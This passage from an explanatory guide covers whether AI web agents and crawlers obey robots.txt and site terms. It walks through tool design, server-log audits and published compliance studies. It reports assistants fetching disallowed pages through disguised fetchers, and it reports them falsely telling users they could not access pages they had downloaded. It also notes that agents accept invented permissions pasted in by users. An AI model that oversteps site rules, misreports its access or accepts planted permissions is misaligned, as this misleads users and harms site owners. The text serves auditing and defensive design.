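2. **Every route to the web goes through the same check.** That includes curl, the browser and outside reading services, which the network can block if it can't see what they are fetching.
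3. **A refusal comes with its reason.** The model can then explain it, and won't mistake a deliberate rule for a fault to work around.
4. **The operator's settings cover actions.** The agent asks before it logs in, posts or accepts terms, and a person completes purchases. The plan that the user approves lists any site that has asked agents to stay away.
5. **The model reads notices and the relevant terms.** It should usually be free to add restraint, but shouldn't be able to override a refusal from the tool.

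For the third step, a tool could return something like this instead of a bare error code:

```
{
  "error": "site_rule",
  "source": "robots.txt",
  "group": "Claude-User",
  "rule": "Disallow: /reviews/",
  "suggestion": "offer the user a link"
}
```

The fifth step uses the most tokens. At ScrapeBench's rate of about four characters to a token, terms of 20,000 characters come to 5,000 tokens, twice Anthropic's estimate for an average web page. A research run over 300 sites would use 1.5 million tokens to read terms of that length. An agent doesn't need the terms to read one public page, so it can leave them until it is about to log in, post, buy or collect many pages. The vendor can also extract the clauses on automation once per site and store them. Imperial and colleagues did roughly this for 1,895 sites and released the results. The model should get the clause itself, because a yes-or-no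 label led to Wiktionary being treated as off limits.

The clause also has to come from the site. Imperial and colleagues warn that an agent which relies on pasted terms will also accept false ones. With their strongest prompt, most of the agents stopped opening the live documents even though the links were there, so a user could paste in an invented permission and the agent would probably accept it.

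The tap-water notice is a hard case for this design. If the resident gave the agent the address, a wildcard rule would produce only a warning, and the model could fetch the page. If the agent found the notice by searching, the tool would refuse, and the most the agent could do by itself is give the resident a link. A vendor could exempt official safety notices, but it would have to maintain a list of who publishes them. Letting the model declare an emergency would be simpler, but users would soon learn what to type to make it do so.

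When people run the software themselves, the robots.txt check is a default they can switch off. The third setting in all2md is "ignore", and Docker's tool lets a developer replace the default User-Agent string, which could change which robots.txt group the agent falls under.

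## Checking whether crawlers and agents comply

A site's owner can see the requests that reach the server but not how a vendor or hobbyist has set up the agent sending them, so checking whether a visitor followed the rules usually starts with the server's log.

### Reading the log

A web server normally records the time of each request, the visitor's IP address, the path, the status code and the User-Agent string. Suppose the lens shop disallows /prices/ for GPTBot, and its log contains these lines, shortened here:

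```
09:14:02  192.0.2.10    GET /robots.txt          200  GPTBot
09:14:05  192.0.2.10    GET /reviews/50mm.html   200  GPTBot
09:31:47  203.0.113.77  GET /prices/lenses.html  200  GPTBot
11:02:10  198.51.100.4  GET /prices/lenses.html  200  Chrome on Windows
```

The visitor at 09:14 requested robots.txt and then a page it allows. The request at 09:31 looks like a violation, but it came from a different network and anyone can use GPTBot's name, so the site owner should check the address against OpenAI's published ranges before blaming OpenAI. The visitor at 11:02 could be a customer, an agent in a customer's browser or a scraper, and the log doesn't show which.

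The owner also needs to know which rules applied when a request was made. Crawlers may rely on a day-old copy of robots.txt, so a request made an hour after the owner adds a rule does not break that rule. With dated copies of the file, the owner can usually work out which rules applied.

A site owner learns more by changing the rules and watching how visitors respond. Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University did this in 2025, using 40 days of the university's web logs and 130 bots that declared a name. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. This would make sense if some operators obey rules only when the rules barely restrict them. A compliance rate measured with mild rules therefore probably overstates how many bots would obey "Disallow: /". The study covers one university's sites, and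 it could link behavior to a particular bot only if the bot gave a name.

### What TollBit's 15% counts

Site owners can also buy analysis of whether crawlers comply. Martinho, Allen and Duarte's *Robotcop* describes a Cloudflare dashboard that shows which AI services honor a site's robots.txt and lets the owner enforce the rules against the rest. TollBit combines data from many sites, and its figures are the most widely quoted.

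According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached URLs that European sites had disallowed. The figure covers only software that identifies itself and loads pages in response to a person's question. It excludes training crawlers, search crawlers and anything that looks like an ordinary browser, so it is not the share of all AI traffic that breaks the rules. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 15% refers to agents or to their visits.

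TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the vendor has promised. Many of these bypasses broke no promise, because OpenAI and Perplexity both exempt visits that a user requested. This difference matters when judging whether a vendor is honest, though it may not matter to a site owner who wants the agent to stay away.

The 15% figure also combines agents with very different rates. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them. More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other page fetcher, and it also reached disallowed pages on the most sites.

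In an earlier TollBit series, cited in TinyFish's *a text file and a handshake*, the share of bots ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% to nearly 13% between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those figures describe bots in general, while the 15% describes page fetchers in Europe, so the 15% can't be read as a continuation of that rise. TollBit sells licensing and access control to publishers and benefits when they think robots.txt is failing, which is a reason to check its definitions but not to dismiss its counts.

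### Test pages that only one assistant knows about

Testers can rarely tell from a busy site's logs which assistant made which request. They can solve this by creating a page at an unguessable address, with no links to it, and giving the address to only one assistant. Any request for the page then almost certainly comes from that assistant or someone acting for it, whatever name or IP address the visitor uses.

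Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a simple version of this test. The testers made two such pages for each of 12 assistants, one that robots.txt allowed and one that it disallowed. Each page contained its own reference number. They pasted the addresses into the chats by hand, asked for a summary and the number, and read the server log.

ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page, but the other nine did. Mistral's assistant fetched it under its real name. Microsoft's Copilot obtained it through Diffbot, a scraping company, whose request looked like Chrome on Linux. xAI's Grok used 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil for a single question. A site owner who searched the log for the names of AI companies would have missed most of this activity.

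The tests took place once, on one small site. A fetch of the disallowed page is still good evidence, because the reference number appeared in the answer. The three results showing no violation are weaker evidence, since an assistant that breaks the rule half the time would pass a single test half the time.

#### Asking the assistant

An assistant's answer about whether it opened a page is poor evidence. In Search Engine World's test, Perplexity said it could not access a page that its fetcher had just downloaded, and other assistants falsely denied access in similar ways. The model may have received only an error message or part of the text.

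Citations are also weak evidence that a service read a page. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's service cited the requested page in nearly every answer but said in 46% of its answers that it couldn't read the page. A tester should ask for something that appears only on the page, such as a random code, and look for the matching request in the log.

### Two test sites in autumn 2026

Chen and colleagues did this on a larger scale between September 15 and November 10, 2026. They ran two sites with the same content, one behind Cloudflare's network with caching turned off and one that answered visitors directly, to check that Cloudflare was not causing the results. They put a tag for each service in the address of every test page and unguessable codes in the text.

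They tested the web tools that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to developers, as well as the consumer apps of ten services. Google's developer tool worked too erratically on the test sites for a full comparison. The table shows the results for the other three developer tools.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gave | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
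| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Different IP addresses | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Requests for robots.txt | None | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None that anyone could attribute to it |

Claude-User read robots.txt in the second before its first page request and again 60 to 70 minutes later, so a new rule can take about an hour to affect it.

xAI's traffic would mislead almost any owner. Its 8,286 requests came from about 1,260 networks. Chen and colleagues looked up the networks behind 100 of the requests and found that 62 belonged to internet or phone companies, not hosting companies. If 1,000 people each asked Grok's developer tool about a different page on a magazine's site, the log would show about 6,000 visits that looked like people browsing on their Macs.

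#### What the robots.txt result shows

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt. They base this on the companies' fetchers not reading the file. No fetch in the study broke a rule, however, because the robots.txt files on both test sites allowed every crawler on every path.

This inference is strong for OpenAI. ChatGPT-User can't follow rules it hasn't received, unless OpenAI reads the file under another name and passes on the result, and OpenAI states in its documentation that the rules may not apply. The inference is weaker for xAI. Every client requests /robots.txt at the same address, so the tester can't put a tag in the request. If xAI's software had requested the file under a browser's name, nobody could have linked that request to xAI.

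The result for Anthropic is also incomplete, because a test with no prohibitions can't show whether Claude-User would have obeyed one. Reading the file is necessary for compliance but doesn't prove it. Search Engine World's test did include a disallowed page, which Claude did not access.

The ten consumer apps were harder to judge. One requested robots.txt before the test page, and five, including ChatGPT, did not. Two never fetched a page. The results for Claude and Meta AI were unclear. Claude-User had read the file 51 minutes earlier, possibly for a different test, and may have been using its saved copy.

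#### Requests to slow down

A busy server can answer with a 503 or 429 code and a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait before retrying. Chen and colleagues set the wait to ten seconds. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after the 503 and did not retry after the 429. Anthropic's fetcher never retried, and xAI's sent its usual five to seven overlapping requests.

No service waited as asked and then tried again, but the owner of an overloaded server would judge the services very differently. Giving up after one request, as Anthropic's fetcher did, puts less load on the server than waiting and retrying, but the user gets no answer from a page that might have worked ten seconds later.

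#### One request, many answers

The log also undercounts how often assistants use a page, because they can reuse a stored copy. In every completed trial, the developer tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a copy of the page fetched for another customer. The ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps did the same across separate logins. OpenAI's tool kept a page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more.

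Cached copies can mislead anyone testing a new rule. If an owner disallows a review on Monday, Claude may quote it on Tuesday from a copy it fetched on Sunday, without having broken the rule. Assistants also cache failures. Anthropic's tool kept reporting a page as broken for up to 11 hours after Chen and colleagues had fixed it, without sending any new requests. A tester therefore needs a new URL for each question.

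### Working back from the answers

An assistant may also get a page from another company's crawler, so its own fetcher never appears in the site's log. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a way to trace which crawler supplied the page in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visitor different details. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked 22 chatbots about the sites and checked which visitors' details appeared in the answers.

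A single match could be luck. The smallest list of possible details had 4,761 entries and a typical site had about 592 distinct visitors, so a chatbot that invented a detail from that list could match some visitor's version about one time in eight. Seiden and colleagues therefore disregarded a visitor if the only evidence was one match on one site.

The researchers identified sources for 18 chatbots. Ten of the chatbots returned details that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and Claude returned details served to Brave's crawler. A site owner who disallows Claude-User may therefore still find the page in Claude's answers, even if Claude-User obeys the rule.

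Seiden and colleagues then took half of the sites offline and disallowed all bots on the other half. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups, and only Duck.ai stopped for both. The researchers say this does not prove a violation, because search engines and AI companies had collected the pages before the rule existed. They did not test a site that disallowed bots from its first day, which would distinguish chatbots that ignored the rule from those that used old copies.

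In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues also tried to infer compliance from ChatGPT's answers. In one test, they asked it for current prices and rankings from five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, and it was right 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the site. It must have found recent information somewhere, but not necessarily on those sites, because price trackers also list Amazon prices and news sites report the Billboard charts.

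Cui and colleagues also tested whether models had been trained on sites that disallow AI crawlers. They gave a model one sentence from such a site and asked it to produce the next. Out of 1,796 sentences, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original 112 times and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 95 times. These matches are much weaker evidence of rule-breaking than they look. The prompt for these models included words from the missing sentence, so a capable model could sometimes reconstruct it without having read it. The sentences all dated from before May 10, 2023, three months before OpenAI published the name GPTBot, so a company could have collected them before the site owner wrote the rule. Cui and colleagues also note that models may get such text through licensing deals or from companies that resell web data.

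Outsiders have no reliable way yet to test whether a company respects a preference such as "train-ai=n". The same crawler request can serve a search index or a training run, and only the company's own records show which.

### Why the results for ChatGPT conflict

The tests of ChatGPT seem to contradict each other.

| Test | When | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, own server | March 28, 2025 | Read robots.txt, then fetched a disallowed page within the same second |
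| Cloudflare, new domains | August 2025 | Read robots.txt and stopped |
| Search Engine World, paired pages | Undated | Left the disallowed page alone |
| TollBit, publishers' logs | First half of 2026 | Reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it |
| Chen and colleagues, tagged pages | September to November 2026 | Never requested robots.txt |

OpenAI's policy change in December 2025 probably explains much of the table, since Cloudflare's test came before it and the two tests with the worst results came after. It doesn't explain the March 2025 result, which might have come from a parsing mistake. The file on that server let ChatGPT-User visit everything except one folder. If the file began with "Allow: /", a parser that stops at the first matching rule, instead of using the longest match, would have read it as permission for the whole site. Cloudflare's file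 disallowed everything, which is much harder to misread.

The methods also count different visitors. A study that identifies bots by name misses any bot that pretends to be Safari, so it would record almost no visits from Grok. It also counts impostors' visits against the company whose name they use, unless somebody checks the IP addresses.

New agents can also look more compliant because they can't break rules that name them until sites write such rules. PPC Land warns that a low bypass count may only mean that few sites have heard of the agent. Cui and colleagues found GPTBot in 13,495 of the 582,281 robots.txt files they collected in 2024, PerplexityBot in 210 and YouBot in 58. Two years later, only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User. A fair comparison would divide each agent's violations by the number of sites that named it and that it visited. TollBit's "nearly half" figure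 is closer to this measure than its 15% figure.

### An audit that a site owner can run

The following test is for assistants that open a page when a user pastes its address. It requires a server log, a text editor and an afternoon or two.

1. **Write down the rule and what would break it.** Check whether the vendor has promised to follow robots.txt for this kind of visit, because that determines whether a fetch is a broken promise or only an unwelcome visit.
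2. **Create two folders**, such as /audit-open/ and /audit-closed/, and disallow the second one for the assistant by name. List only the folder in robots.txt, since anyone can read the file and learn the addresses in it.
3. **Wait a day**, so that no visitor has a valid reason to use an old copy of the rules.
4. **Put pages with random names in both folders**, one pair for each question. Give each page ordinary text and its own random code, link to it from nowhere, and keep a list of which assistant receives which address.
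5. **Paste each address into a new chat** and ask for a summary and the code. Alternate between open and closed pages and spread the questions over several days. Don't open the pages in a browser.
6. **Search the log for each address**, whatever name the visitor gave. Compare the IP addresses with the vendor's published list, if there is one.

The open pages are there for comparison. If the assistant doesn't fetch them either, its failure to fetch the closed ones isn't evidence that it obeys robots.txt.

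#### How many pairs

One fetch of a closed page shows that an assistant can break the rule, but showing that it rarely does so takes more tests. If an assistant breaks the rule with probability p each time, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible after n tests without a violation, which is roughly 3/n for larger samples.

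| Closed pages left alone | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% |
| 3 of 3 | 63% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 30 of 30 | 10% |
| 60 of 60 | 5% |

Thirty pairs per assistant is a reasonable compromise. The calculation treats the tests as independent, but a fetcher usually runs the same code every time, so 30 questions in one hour provide less evidence than 30 over a week. Running a few pairs with the rule under the wildcard is also useful, because some vendors may treat a general rule differently from one that names their agent.

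#### Reading the results

| What the log and the answer show | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| A robots.txt request and an open page, but no closed page | The assistant follows the file |
| A robots.txt request, then the closed page | The assistant read the rule and did not apply it, or the file has a mistake |
| The closed page, with no robots.txt request under that name | The vendor does not apply the file to this kind of visit |
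| The closed page, fetched by an apparent browser | The assistant uses an undeclared fetcher or an outside scraper |
| Neither page | A firewall, a vendor's blocklist or a fault, so the test shows nothing about the rule |
| The right code, but no request in the log | An incomplete log or a copy from somewhere else, such as the site's own delivery network |
| A claim that the page was unavailable, but a request with code 200 | The server delivered the page, whatever the assistant says |

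If the assistant ignores the rule, the site owner can complain to the vendor and attach the log lines, or block the fetcher. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) tested network-level blockers and found that they protect sites better than robots.txt does, but also have limitations.

#### Crawlers

An owner can't make GPTBot visit on request, so a test of crawlers takes longer. The owner can link 50 new pages from the home page, put ten of them in a folder that robots.txt disallows, and read the log after a month. Two fetches of open pages would be almost no evidence of compliance, because a crawler that ignored the rule and chose links at random would have a four-in-five chance of missing the folder each time. Over 30 fetches, it would miss the folder every time only about once in 800 tries (0.8³⁰). Real crawlers don't choose at random, but one that has fetched 30 open pages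 and no disallowed ones is very probably obeying the file.

### Tests for a developer

A developer can see the agent's requests and reasoning, and can configure a private server to misbehave. The expected results follow from the robots.txt standard and ordinary web practice.

| What the test server does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Returns 404 for robots.txt | Fetch the page |
| Returns 503 for robots.txt | Treat the whole site as off limits |
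| Disallows /reviews/ but allows /reviews/lenses | Fetch the lens page and no other review |
| Names the agent in one group and has stricter wildcard rules | Follow only the group that names it |
| Redirects to a page on another host | Check that host's robots.txt before following |
| Returns 503 with a ten-second Retry-After for a page | Wait at least ten seconds or give up |
| Disallows a page that the agent could also reach with curl or a browser | Stay away by every route |

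Ordinary code parses the rules, so each test needs only one run per release. Compliance with notices and terms of service depends on the model's judgment, which can change with the wording of a request, as ScrapeBench showed. Measuring the violation rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence therefore takes about 100 runs (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96).

To catch over-refusals, the developer should run the same number of tests on pages with no restrictions, in the same mix of wordings.
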